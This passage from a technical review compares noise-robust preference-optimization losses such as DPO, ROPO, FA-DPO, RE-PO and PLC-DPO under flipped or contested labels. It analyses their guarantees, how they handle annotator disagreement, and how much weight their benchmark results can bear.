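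The average flip rate is a poor guide in such cases. Suppose medical prompts make up one fifth of the data and have 60% of their labels flipped, while the rest have 10% flipped. The average is 20%, which looks safe. If p* = 0.9 on all prompts, recorded labels favour the better response 82% of the time on non-medical prompts but only 42% of the time on medical ones. The table shows the preference probability that a model trained with each loss would assign to the better response, given unlimited labels and the ability to treat the two kinds of prompt separately.

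| Loss | Other prompts, η = 0.1 | Medical prompts, η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | no finite optimum | 0.37 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Sigmoid | 1 | 0 |

Every loss trains the model to prefer the wrong answer on the medical prompts, because the flip rate must stay below one half for each kind of prompt separately. The sigmoid loss, which tolerates uniform flips best, also produces the most confidence in the wrong answer. rDPO makes errors on the other prompts too, because even the correct average flip rate is too high for them.

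A less flexible model could avoid this if it had to apply one rule to both kinds of prompt, because it would then learn from the pooled labels, 74% of which favour the better response. Methods that estimate a flip rate for each pair depend on similar generalisation from cleaner data.

### What symmetric losses still guarantee

When the flip rate η_x differs between pairs, a symmetric loss on pair x becomes 1 − 2η_x times its clean value, plus a constant. The noise therefore reweights the pairs. Manwani and Sastry showed that the 0–1 loss keeps its optimum if every flip rate is below one half and some available model has a clean loss of zero. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry extended the result to other non-negative symmetric losses. A model with zero clean loss has no loss on any pair, so no positive reweighting can make another model better.

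Contested pairs violate the second condition. If honest annotators split 60 to 40, any model must contradict at least 40% of their labels, so its average sigmoid loss on the pair is at least 0.4. What survives is a bound. Let R be the lowest achievable clean loss. Comparing the reweighted losses shows that the model with the lowest noisy loss has a clean loss of at most

R · (1 − 2η_min)/(1 − 2η_max),

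where η_min and η_max are the lowest and highest flip rates. If they are 0.1 and 0.3, noise can at most double the loss. If the 19% disagreement between labellers in the study by Zheng and colleagues was all honest, R would be at least 0.11 and at most 0.19 for the sigmoid loss, and the bound would be between 0.21 and 0.38. An untrained model, with every margin at zero, has a loss of 0.5, so the guarantee is weak.

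A model that can set each margin freely does not need the second condition, because reweighting a pair cannot change which response ranks higher. The condition matters when pairs share parameters. Suppose a model can only be detailed everywhere or brief everywhere, and annotators unanimously prefer detail on 60 of every 100 pairs and brevity on the other 40. If 30% of labels flip on the first kind and none on the second, the net count of labels for detail on the first kind falls from 60 to 24, while the count for brevity on the second stays at 40. The sigmoid loss then favours brevity, even though no flip rate exceeds 30%. A uniform flip rate would have shrunk both counts by the same factor.

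### FA-DPO: flip rates from features of the pair

Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), the method in *When Human Preferences Flip*, takes the exact loss for noisy labels described earlier and gives each pair its own flip rate:

−log[(1 − ε_x)σ(m) + ε_xσ(−m)].

A logistic regression predicts ε_x from six features: the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards. Training starts by updating only this flip model, then alternates between updating it and updating the language model.

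The gradient weight is

σ(−m) · (1 − 2ε_x)σ(m)/[(1 − 2ε_x)σ(m) + ε_x].

With ε_x = 0.2, a label at a margin of −4 has a weight of 0.05, compared with 0.98 under DPO. The weight is zero at ε_x = 0.5 and negative above that, where training favors the response the label rejected. In principle this could correct for the wrong labels on the medical prompts.

Two theorems support the method. The first shows that the loss has the same optimum as training on clean labels if the flip model is correct. The second shows that the flip model converges to the correct parameters if the language model's preference probabilities are already correct. Because each theorem assumes that one of the two models is correct, neither shows that the alternating procedure reaches the correct solution when both start out wrong.

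The features also prevent FA-DPO from learning that annotators err in favour of longer responses, which is an important kind of noise. The features do not change when the two responses swap places, so the flip model gives a label for the longer response the same chance of being wrong as a label for the shorter one. FA-DPO can still learn that annotators err more often when the lengths differ greatly.

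The researchers simulated flips with a randomly initialised logistic model that used the same kinds of features. They adjusted the model so that the intended share of pairs had a flip probability of at least 0.8, then flipped those pairs. The table shows accuracy on clean test pairs from UltraFeedback.

| Model and flip rate | DPO | ROPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, none added | 68.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
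| Pythia-1B, 0.2 | 58.6% | 58.9% | 69.8% |
| Pythia-1B, 0.4 | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.4 | 65.0% | 66.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral-7B, 0.4 | 62.1% | 64.4% | 78.5% |

FA-DPO's accuracy barely changes as flips increase, which is impressive, but the test favoured FA-DPO because whether a pair flipped depended entirely on its features, through the same type of function that FA-DPO fits. The researchers did make the task harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features in these runs. The rows with no added flips are the best guide to natural noise. In those rows, Pythia's accuracy was about five points higher with FA-DPO than with DPO, but its win rate on UltraFeedback was no better (66.9% against 67.0%).

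The order of training also mattered. On a cleaned version of Anthropic-HH with 20% of the labels flipped, fitting the flip model first raised the win rate from 53% to 83% at one setting of the alternation, which suggests that mistakes made early in training are hard to undo.

### RE-PO: one reliability per annotator

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the noise to the annotator instead. It gives each annotator k a reliability a_k, the probability that a label from that annotator is right. It uses expectation–maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between estimating unknown values and refitting the model to those estimates. The method was first called RPO, and the paper was later published at ICLR 2026.

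The first step computes the probability w that each label is right:

w = a_kσ(m)/[a_kσ(m) + (1 − a_k)σ(−m)].

In log-odds, this adds the annotator's record to the model's opinion: log(w/(1 − w)) = m + log(a_k/(1 − a_k)). The second step trains the language model on

wℓ(m) + (1 − w)ℓ(−m),

and sets a_k to the average w of the annotator's labels. In practice, RE-PO updates a_k after each batch, moving it 10% of the way towards the batch average from a starting value of 0.9.

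RE-PO reverses labels only from annotators whose estimated reliability is below one half, although Cao and colleagues write that the loss reverses the direction of training when w approaches zero. Their formulas give a gradient weight of w − σ(m), which is positive for any annotator with a reliability above one half. With a_k = 0.9 and a margin of −4, for example, w is 0.14 and the weight is 0.12, so the label has little effect but still moves training slightly in its original direction.

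The weight also equals that of the exact loss with ε = 1 − a_k. If a dataset has only one annotator, RE-PO is therefore the exact loss for uniform flips, with the flip rate estimated during training. This applies to the paper's main experiments. Their two datasets do not identify annotators, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one virtual annotator.

In those experiments, RE-PO raised Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark scored by a language model, from 28.5% with DPO to 35.5%. Llama-3-8B rose from 40.8% to 44.1%. Mistral's larger gain depended on setting the starting reliability to 0.9. At 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55, it scored between 30.9% and 31.4%. Since scores were similar on both sides of 0.9, the peak there may be partly due to chance.

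MultiPref, with 227 identified annotators in its training data, is a more relevant test. RE-PO beat DPO there by 3.0 points with Mistral and 4.4 with Llama. Most annotators had estimated reliabilities close to 1, but a minority had much lower ones. Cao and colleagues interpret this minority as noisy annotators, but it could equally include careful people with unusual tastes. Suppose someone makes no labelling mistakes but prefers brevity where most prefer detail, and therefore agrees with the majority on 60% of pairs. Once the model has confidently learned the majority's preferences, this person's estimated reliability tends towards 0.6, the same as for a careless annotator who gets 40% of labels wrong. RE-PO then discounts all of this person's labels, including those on which everyone agrees.

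### PLC-DPO: reversing labels and neutralising ties

Posterior label correction, or PLC-DPO, adds a third possibility, that a pair has no clear winner. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, start by standardising each margin as z = (m − μ)/s, where μ and s are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of the margins. Each pair then receives three weights that add up to 1:

- clean, proportional to π_c · e^(z/τ)
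- flipped, proportional to π_f · e^(−z/τ)
- tied, proportional to π_t · e^(−|z|/τ′)

The π terms are fixed starting weights, and the temperatures τ and τ′ control how sharply the weights change with z. The clean weight multiplies the DPO loss, the flipped weight multiplies the DPO loss on the reversed label, and the tied weight multiplies log(1 + e^|m|), which pulls the margin towards zero. Training begins with plain DPO, then gradually mixes in this corrected loss, mainly on pairs where one weight dominates.

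Because z compares a pair's margin with the average, PLC-DPO can reverse a label that matches the model's ranking. Suppose the average margin is 2, the standard deviation is 1, and a pair has a margin of 0.5. With equal starting weights and both temperatures at 1, the flipped weight is 0.91, so the corrected loss pushes the margin down even though it is positive. Cho and colleagues caution that the weights are not calibrated probabilities, and their measurements support this. As they raised the rate of artificial flips from 0.05 to 0.30, the average flipped weight rose from 0.27 to 0.47, staying far above the artificial rate.

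They compared the method with DPO trained on the same data, across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, using a reward model as the judge. PLC-DPO's average win rate was 60.5%. Nearly all of this advantage came from two of the four datasets:

| Training data | RE-PO | ROPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 48.0% | 59.6% | 60.7% |
| HH-Golden | 50.4% | 39.0% | 74.3% |
| Nectar-60k | 49.9% | 34.6% | 50.6% |
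| ORPO-mix-40k | 48.8% | 48.9% | 50.2% |

With 30% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO reached about 72% on Nectar and 70% on ORPO-mix, slightly ahead of ROPO on both. Much of the gain seems to come from the ability to reverse labels. In an ablation with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the flipped state lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the tied state lowered it only to 57.6%.

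RE-PO averaged 49.2% overall in this retest, which is no improvement over DPO. But the training datasets did not include MultiPref, so the result provides little evidence about RE-PO's value when annotators are known.

PLC-DPO relies on the model's margins, so an early error could reinforce itself. Cho and colleagues checked the flipped weights against a separate reward model on 8,000 pairs without added flips. In 78% of comparisons, a pair whose label the reward model disagreed with had a higher flipped weight than a pair whose label it agreed with. This shows that the weights carry information beyond the training labels. But the reward model was also the judge in the main experiments, so any bias it shares with the trained models would make both results look better. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge on 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, PLC-DPO and ROPO scored almost the same, at 56.8% and 56.5%.

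### What identifies a flip rate from one label?

A dataset of 20,000 pairs with one label each has 20,000 binary observations, too few to determine both the preferences and a separate flip rate for each pair. Even unlimited labels could not separate p* from the flip rate η, as noted earlier. For example, the 42% share on medical prompts fits a p* of 0.9 with 60% of labels flipped, but also a p* of 0.42 with no flips.

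Each method chooses between such explanations by assuming that noise depends on something observable. In FA-DPO, it depends on length, log-probability and implicit reward. Topic is not among these features, so FA-DPO would detect the problem with medical prompts only if those prompts differed from others on the features it does use.

RE-PO would fail to detect the problem if all annotators made the same mistakes on medical prompts, because each would have the same overall reliability of about 0.8. It could succeed if the noise depended on the annotator rather than the topic. For example, if one fifth of annotators flipped 60% of their labels on every topic and the rest flipped 10%, the reliabilities would be 0.4 and 0.9, and RE-PO would learn to reverse the first group's labels. It would not detect the paid contributor in the earlier password-manager example, because someone who mislabels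 only a few prompts has a reliability close to 1.

PLC-DPO relies on the model learning the general rule before the exception. It would then correctly flag the medical labels as flipped. But it would also flag a correct exception, such as the earlier example of preferring brief answers in emergencies, because the two look the same from the labels.

RE-PO's own theorem shows this dependence. Cao and colleagues prove that the updates converge to an annotator's true reliability if the model's preference probabilities already equal p* and are not all one half, so they treat one of the two unknowns, p*, as already known. Their simulations with a 0.5-billion-parameter model closely recovered the reliabilities, but the added flips were random, so the true preferences remained the dominant pattern in the data. In the two-annotator simulation, both annotators labelled the same dataset, so each pair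 had two labels.

### If 60% of people prefer A

So far, the target has been the preference that honest annotators would express, but on contested pairs honest annotators disagree. RE-PO assumes that every pair has one noise-free preference, and minimizing a symmetric loss gives the same model as if that were true. When 60% of people prefer response A, the model that minimizes this loss always writes A.

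DPO with a low β can remove a minority's preferred answer almost as thoroughly as a tolerant loss. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B and the reference model writes each equally often, the best DPO model writes A 60% of the time when β is 1, 69% when β is 0.5, and 98% when β is 0.1. But DPO's margin still reflects the 60–40 split.

The case for always writing A rests on four premises:

1. The model must give everyone the same kind of answer, because it does not know who is asking.
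2. The labels come from a fair sample of its users.
3. Everyone's satisfaction counts equally, and a wrong answer costs each person the same.
4. The aim is to satisfy as many people as possible.

On these premises, the model should always write A, which satisfies 60% of users. Copying the split by writing A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time would satisfy only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

The second and third premises are doubtful in practice. Paid annotators may differ from users, and a binary label does not record how much someone cares. If the wrong answer harms a member of the minority twice as much as a member of the majority, always writing A causes an average harm of 0.8, while always writing B causes an average harm of 0.6.

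The opposing argument is that this policy erases a minority. That argument depends on four premises. First, the disagreement must reflect lasting differences between people, since ignoring a slip wrongs nobody. Second, the same people must lose repeatedly. If a different 40% were in the minority on each prompt, everyone would get the answer they prefer about 60% of the time, whereas if the same 40% always lost, they would never get it, even though average satisfaction would be the same. Third, such a pattern must be unfair even when average satisfaction is as high as possible. Fourth, the model must have an alternative, such as asking a question, covering both options or adapting to the user.

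The two arguments differ on this last premise. The majority argument assumes that the model must give a single answer, while under the minority argument it can give more than one. A model asked what to do in San Diego could mention both the zoo and the craft beer, but it cannot learn to do so from a preference pair in which each answer mentions only one, whatever the loss. The majority argument therefore seems right about choosing between two fixed answers for an unknown user. It does not justify treating the minority's labels as errors, because a developer who later wanted to offer both options or adapt to users would need the information in those labels.

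Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, propose a different way to choose a single answer. Their method leaves the trained model unchanged and selects among several candidate responses, using ratings R from several people. It picks the candidate with the highest

−(1/b) · log(average of e^(−bR)),

where b sets the degree of caution. Suppose five people rate A at 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, and B at 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4. A has the higher average, 3.4 against 3.2. With b = 1, however, A scores 1.9 and B scores 3.1, so the method chooses B. This protects people from answers they strongly dislike, but it can also favour bland answers over ones that most people love. When several human ratings are unavailable, which is usual, the method substitutes variation in a reward model's scores, which may not reflect how people differ.

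### How much apparent noise is legitimate difference?

Annotators disagree often, and the evidence on human labels suggests that most of the recorded disagreement comes from differences in judgement. Cho and colleagues divide MultiPref into 4,413 pairs with unanimous preferences, 4,774 with divergent preferences and 1,274 on which most annotators chose a tie. All annotators therefore agree on a winner in fewer than half of the pairs.

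These figures do not show how many labels are mistakes. If every pair had one right answer and each of four annotators missed it 12% of the time, annotators would make opposing choices on 39% of pairs, ignoring ties. *Diverging Preferences* reports the same share for MultiPref. Zou and colleagues found that human ratings of the same responses vary substantially and suggest that this variation is intrinsic, but mistakes also produce variation. The reasons for disagreement reported by Yeh and colleagues and in *Diverging Preferences* are better evidence, and they favour legitimate differences over mistakes as the explanation.

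Knowing why an annotator preferred an answer may not settle whether the label is noise. An annotator might choose a longer answer because they want more detail, which is a legitimate taste, or because they mistake length for accuracy, which is a bias, and the label is the same either way. A developer who wants accurate answers could reasonably treat the biased label as noise, while one who wants to please users might keep both.

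UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's scores, so a surprising label there is not a minority's opinion. The case for protecting dissent applies to human data such as MultiPref, but most experiments on robust losses use artificial flips or AI labels. On MultiPref, PLC-DPO gave its tied state an average weight of 0.081 for unanimous pairs, 0.090 for divergent pairs and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. These differences are statistically clear but tiny. On average, more than 90% of the weight on a divergent pair still goes to the clean and flipped states, which both treat one response as better.

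### What several labels per pair would allow

Several labels per pair can be used to test whether disagreement looks like slips. In the example with a 12% slip rate, about 16% of the pairs with opposing choices would split two against two, and the rest three against one. If honest annotators were evenly divided on every pair, 43% of the pairs with opposing choices would split two against two. A large excess of even splits would therefore be evidence against a uniform slip rate, although it could also come from a few confusing pairs on which everyone slips often.

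Asking the same people to label the same pairs again would separate the two explanations better, because people usually repeat their preferences but not their slips. Suppose a person contradicts their own earlier label on 10% of pairs, and two different people disagree on 30%. If slips are independent and equally common for everyone, the slip rate is about 5%, and the two people's underlying preferences differ on 25% of pairs. If people remember their first answers and repeat them, this method would underestimate the slip rate.

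Developers would also need to keep the individual votes. Majority voting reduces accidental errors. If each of three annotators errs 20% of the time, the majority errs about 10% of the time. But when people split 60 to 40 on a pair, majority voting produces a single label that looks as certain as any other. Training DPO on every vote preserves the split, and recording who cast each vote would let developers check whether the same people are repeatedly outvoted.

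Four votes on one pair are still too few to measure its p* accurately. When p* is 0.6, four annotators agree unanimously about 16% of the time, so some contested pairs will look clear. On the same budget, labelling every pair four times would also cut the number of pairs to a quarter. A cheaper plan is to collect repeated labels on a random sample, use them to estimate how slips and differences vary by topic and annotator, and label the remaining pairs once.

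## What comparisons between methods show

Most theorems about noise tolerance assume unlimited labels and training that reaches the optimum. In practice, developers have thousands of pairs and stop training after an epoch or two. Plain DPO can still perform well under those conditions, and the measured differences between loss functions depend heavily on how the test is designed.

### When plain DPO is robust enough

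*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses models trained for a limited number of steps with DPO, IPO or the hinge-based SLiC. In its setup, the correct answer to each prompt is one of two, such as "yes" or "no". The network represents each prompt as a unit vector with d coordinates. Vectors for "yes" prompts cluster around one direction and those for "no" prompts around another, and a parameter γ measures how tightly they cluster. The risk is the share of new pairs that the trained model ranks in the wrong order.

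With n training pairs and a uniform flip rate η, the theorem states that the risk is very likely to stay below

c · exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))),

provided that

η ≤ 1/2 − C · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log n/n),

where c and C are constants. The theorem also requires a large enough angle between the two directions.

The flip rate appears only in the second formula, so noise below that limit does not weaken the guarantee. With d = 512 and leaving out c, the bound is about 10⁻¹⁵ at γ = 1, 0.06 at γ = 1/4 and 0.47 at γ = 1/8, which is hardly better than guessing. The condition on η implies that the required number of pairs grows roughly with 1/(1 − 2η)², the same factor as in the earlier scoring argument. Raising the flip rate from 0.2 to 0.4 therefore requires about nine times as many pairs, as does loosening the clusters from γ = 1 to γ = 1/4.

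The guarantee covers only early training, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. At that stage, as shown earlier, flips hardly change the direction of the average update. The risk also depends only on the order of the responses, which DPO preserves better than the size of the margins.

Im and Li fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on Anthropic's persona evaluations, which test for particular attitudes, and averaged ten runs at each flip rate. They measured separation as the distance between the average embeddings of the two groups, which was 18.3 for "willingness to make acausal trades" and 5.1 for "desire to remove safety precautions". Accuracy stayed high up to a larger flip rate on the first behaviour than on the second. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated both behaviours better and tolerated more noise, while a 3-billion-parameter model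 did worse on both measures. These results, from two behaviours and three models, support the predicted trend but do not establish a threshold for other datasets.

They also suggest that the theorem should hold with the average flip rate if rates vary between examples, but this fails when the errors depend on content. Suppose 40% of labels flip on "yes" prompts and none on "no" prompts, for an average of 20%, and the average directions for the two kinds of prompt are 60° apart. The first update pushes the model's score for "yes" along 0.2 times the "yes" direction minus the whole "no" direction. On a typical "yes" prompt, the score changes in proportion to 0.2 − cos 60° = −0.3, so the model starts to answer "no" to everything. With a uniform 20% flip rate, the change is proportional to 0.6 × (1 − cos 60°) = +0.3, which is in the correct direction.

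Plain DPO is therefore a reasonable choice for a short run on many pairs if the starting model already separates good responses from bad ones, the error rate is well below one half, and the errors are unrelated to content. In the one-epoch experiments by Nishimori and colleagues, which fit this description, flipping 30% of the labels lowered DPO's score by 3.0 points on Anthropic-HH and 3.3 on UltraFeedback. For poorly separated data, Im and Li recommend a robust method such as Dr. DPO, but they leave the analysis of robust losses to future work.

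### Flip rates of one half and above

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) tested flip rates above the one-half ceiling. They trained Llama-3.2-3B in three rounds, starting with 12,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH. After each round, the model generated new responses, a reward model labelled them, and they flipped labels at the chosen rate. In ordinary repeated DPO, the model from one round becomes the reference model for the next. TPMM-DPO instead builds the reference model by taking a weighted average of all previous models' parameters.

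The score is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1-nano preferred the trained model's output to that of the model before preference training. A score of 50% means no net improvement, and a lower score means training made the model worse. Both methods have the same first round.

| Flip rate | Round 1 | DPO, round 2 | DPO, round 3 | TPMM-DPO, round 2 | TPMM-DPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
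| 0 | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 66.1% | 70.8% |
| 0.1 | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 62.9% | 68.4% |
| 0.3 | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 57.4% | 58.9% |
| 0.5 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 51.3% | 50.1% |
| 0.7 | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 48.5% | 46.4% |

At a flip rate of 0.5 the labels carry no information, and every score is within sampling error of 50% (about 1.6 points with 1,000 test prompts). At 0.7 most labels mark the worse response as better, and the model learns more of the reversed preference with further rounds.

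TPMM-DPO's results at flip rates of 0.1 and 0.3 are better evidence for the method than its smaller decline at high flip rates, which Fu and Xue describe as stronger robustness. At 0.7, a result of 46.4% instead of 42.8% means only that the method learned less from labels that were mostly wrong. No method could have recovered the right preferences from those labels alone, because of the one-half ceiling.

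Those rows also show that noise shortens the useful period of training. Repeated DPO improved in every round when no labels were flipped, but it peaked in the second round at flip rates of 0.1 and 0.3. A developer using plain DPO on noisy data might gain more from stopping early than from another round.

### Results from several papers

The next table gives win rates at 0%, 20% and 40% added flips, in that order. Dashes mark omitted combinations. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the opponents differ between rows.

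| Test | Judge, opponent and repeats | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Symmetric or mixed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishimori and colleagues: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Anthropic-HH | GPT-4o-mini; reference responses; 10 sampling seeds | 84.5 / 81.8 / 79.6 | 84.3 / 80.8 / 79.7 | 84.4 / 81.6 / 79.7 | Sigmoid: 85.8 / 84.4 / 82.1; ROPO's loss: 86.3 / 83.6 / 81.2 |
| Nishimori and colleagues: same model, UltraFeedback | As above | 60.3 / 58.3 / 55.5 | 60.2 / 56.8 / 54.4 | 60.4 / 58.1 / 55.2 | Sigmoid: 63.3 / 63.5 / 60.7; ROPO's loss: 62.9 / 62.9 / 58.4 |
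| Liang and colleagues: Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | GPT-4; text-davinci-003; no repeats shown | 90.6 / 86.2 / 82.7 | 76.3 / 63.6 / 58.9 | – / – / 83.3 | ROPO's loss: 89.2 / 87.6 / 86.3 |
| Luo and colleagues: Qwen2.5-1.5B, UltraFeedback | Reward model; DPO on clean labels; 3 training seeds | 50 / 41.7 / – | – / 36.6 / – | – / 46.6 / – | – |
| Qu and colleagues: Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | GPT-5.1; DPO on the same noisy labels; no repeats shown | – / 50 / 50 | – / 39.1 / 42.6 | – / 66.4 / 70.6 | Sigmoid weighting: – / 72.1 / 68.3 |
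| Qu and colleagues: same model, Anthropic-HH | As above | – / 50 / 50 | – / 39.6 / 45.4 | – / 62.6 / 61.1 | Sigmoid weighting: – / 72.5 / 60.0 |

The table counts a tie as half a win in the two rows from Qu and colleagues. Their "sigmoid weighting" comes from an ablation that multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a fixed weight σ(m) instead of a learned one. DPO's gradient weight is σ(−m), so the product is σ(m)σ(−m), which is the gradient weight of the sigmoid loss. The ablation therefore serves as an independent test of the sigmoid loss, although Qu and colleagues did not present it as one.

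Their results also agree with the earlier calculation that Dr. DPO at its default setting minimises the sigmoid loss in large batches. Dr. DPO and the sigmoid weighting scored within three points of each other on both datasets at all three flip rates.

In the table, cDPO never clearly beats DPO and often does worse. The symmetric and mixed losses beat DPO in every comparison with added label flips.

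If a loss tolerates noise better than DPO, its lead over DPO should grow with the flip rate. The sigmoid loss's lead grew by only about one point on Anthropic-HH and two on UltraFeedback between 0% and 40% flips. The results for ROPO's loss are less consistent. In Liang and colleagues' own test, it went from behind DPO to ahead of it as the flip rate rose. In the retest by Nishimori and colleagues, its lead hardly changed, going from 1.8 to 1.6 points on Anthropic-HH and from 2.6 to 2.9 on UltraFeedback. The retest supports the claim that the loss improves on DPO, but not that the improvement comes from tolerating the added flips.

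### Why the gaps differ

Part of the variation comes from measuring win rates in percentage points. A one-point change is a larger change in log-odds when the win rate is close to 0% or 100%. In the Nishimori experiments, DPO lost 4.9 points on Anthropic-HH and 4.8 on UltraFeedback, but its log-odds of winning fell by 0.33 and 0.20. In log-odds, the sigmoid loss's leads at 40% flips were 0.16 and 0.21, which are much closer to each other than the leads of 2.5 and 5.2 points in the table.

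The length of training also matters, but differences between losses can show up even after short training. Qu and colleagues found large gaps after only one epoch.

Some of these gaps may have little to do with noise. Suppose honest annotators agree on every pair, 20% of labels flip, each method knows the flip rate, and all methods use the same β. The optimal margin is then 0.30 for IPO, 0.75 for cDPO and 1.39 for DPO, while rDPO and the sigmoid loss have no finite optimum. On TL;DR, the scores follow the same order: 29.3% for IPO, 39.1% for cDPO, 50% for DPO, 66.4% for rDPO and 72.1% for the sigmoid loss. At 40% flips, the optimal margins for IPO and cDPO are almost equal, and so are their scores.

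The judge may therefore have favored the losses that moved the model furthest from its starting point. The test doesn't include a plain DPO run with a smaller β or results without added label flips, either of which would help to separate this effect from noise tolerance.

It can also be unclear which method a name refers to, both because some formulas are misprinted, as in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* and the appendix by Nishimori and colleagues, and because papers credit the same name to different sources. Cho and colleagues attribute their rDPO baseline to a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues, not to Chowdhury and colleagues. It may therefore be a different method, so the table leaves out their scores.

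### Added flips in data that already contain errors

A column labelled "0%" means that the researchers added no flips, not that the labels were clean. Im and Li cite estimates of 25–30% noise in Anthropic-HH, which is why they chose a different dataset for their own experiments. If a dataset already has a uniform flip rate η₀ and researchers flip a further share a, the total rate is

η₀ + a − 2η₀a.

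If η₀ is 0.25, for example, added noise rates of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 give total noise rates of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45. Some of the 25% is probably honest disagreement, so the real totals may be lower.

The "true" flip rate that Nishimori and colleagues gave rDPO was the rate of the flips they added, which excludes errors already in the dataset. The correction therefore recovers the probabilities in the original dataset, errors included, and with no added flips it reduces to plain DPO. Such a test can show whether rDPO undoes artificial noise, but not how it would handle the noise already present.

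Tests that score a model by its agreement with recorded labels have a related weakness, because errors in those labels shrink the measured differences between models. If 25% of the test labels are wrong at random, a model with 90% true accuracy scores 70% and one with 80% scores 65%, so a ten-point difference in accuracy appears as five points.

### Judges, settings and small tests

Nearly all of these experiments use language models as judges, and changing the judge can change the result. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with several methods and scored each method twice by its win rate against DPO on the 80 prompts of the Vicuna set.

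| Method | Skywork reward model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 76.9% | 61.3% |
| ROPO | 71.9% | 55.0% |
| rDPO (as named by Cho and colleagues) | 55.0% | 48.8% |

When Claude replaced the reward model as judge, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO fell from 27 points to 11, and ROPO's fell from 22 to 5. A score on 80 prompts has a standard error of about 5 points, which is too small to explain most of the change. The reward model appears to give more credit than Claude does for some property of responses that the robust methods increase.

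The noise tests used the same small prompt set and showed an implausible trend. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ROPO's win rate against DPO trained without added flips rose from 55% with 10% of labels flipped to 65% with 20% flipped. Extra flips should not improve a model, so a ten-point difference in a single run on 80 prompts is weak evidence about a loss.

Researchers who propose a method also tend to choose settings that favour it. The method by Qu and colleagues ignores predictions in its outer loop that fall below a confidence threshold set by the user. On TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, it beat DPO outright in 61.6% of comparisons with a threshold of 0.60, but in only 54.6% at 0.55 and 50.9% at 0.70. The 0.60 result put it first on this measure, but at either of the other two thresholds it would have ranked below Dr. DPO, which scored 55.4%.

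Baselines can have the opposite problem. In Cho and colleagues' tests, ROPO's win rate against DPO averaged 46.7% across the 57 combinations, with a low of 12.7%. They used one fixed recipe for each method, so such a low score may reflect a setting that did not suit the dataset. Still, a method that needs careful tuning on each dataset is less useful when nobody has clean labels to tune it with.

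### Errors with a pattern

Random flips are the easiest noise to simulate, and most of these losses have guarantees for them. The ranking of the losses can reverse when errors follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random flips with flips that favour shorter responses, using Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic-HH. Dr. DPO fell below plain DPO once the length-dependent flips reached 20%, probably because it treats correct labels for longer responses as outliers after the model has learned that shorter is better.

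With random flips, *CompassDPO* ranks Dr. DPO as the strongest of its baselines on safety data. This is compatible with the earlier result because the earlier test used a different kind of error. A good score under random flips therefore does not reliably predict performance when annotators share a bias.

rDPO did much better than DPO in the test by Afzali and colleagues, where the noise favoured longer responses, although its correction also assumes uniform flips. Its score was about the same at noise rates of 30% and 50%, which suggests that something other than an accurate correction was responsible, possibly its stronger push towards large margins.

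*DeDPO* (2026), a study of image generation, used a vision-language model to label pairs of images, and 80% of the labels matched human preferences. It then made a comparison dataset by flipping 20% of the human labels at random. The two datasets have the same error rate, but the model's errors followed identifiable patterns. Comparing losses on datasets matched in this way would separate the effect of the error rate from the effect of the pattern of errors, and developers could do the same for text.

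Ties are another kind of noise that flipped labels do not reproduce. Cho and colleagues, who proposed PLC-DPO, replaced 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores. PLC-DPO, which has a separate state for ties, then had a win rate of 68.5% against DPO trained on the same data, up from 58.3% before the replacement. RE-PO's win rate after the replacement was 51.6%. Although the test was run by the method's proposers, the size of PLC-DPO's gain suggests that being able to ignore a pair may matter as much as being able to reverse its label.

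### Retests without added noise

Tests on unaltered labels avoid the artificial flips, although they cannot show which labels were wrong. On UltraFeedback, the largest of these tests broadly repeats the pattern from the cross-paper table. Averaging the seven benchmarks reported by Cho and colleagues gives these win rates against DPO:

| Model | cDPO | Dr. DPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.3% | 50.8% | 51.3% |
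| Phi-2 | 46.4% | 51.1% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.5% | 47.4% | 59.3% |

cDPO trails DPO with all three models, while ROPO leads clearly with two of them. Dr. DPO shows no consistent advantage, in contrast to its results in the tests by Qu and colleagues. Batch size is a possible explanation, since Dr. DPO approaches plain DPO as batches become smaller.

ROPO succeeded on UltraFeedback but averaged below 50% on all three of the other datasets in the same study. Choosing between ROPO and DPO based on UltraFeedback alone would therefore have led to the wrong choice for those datasets. UltraFeedback's labels also come from GPT-4, so even a consistent result there would be weak evidence of how well a method handles human annotators' mistakes.

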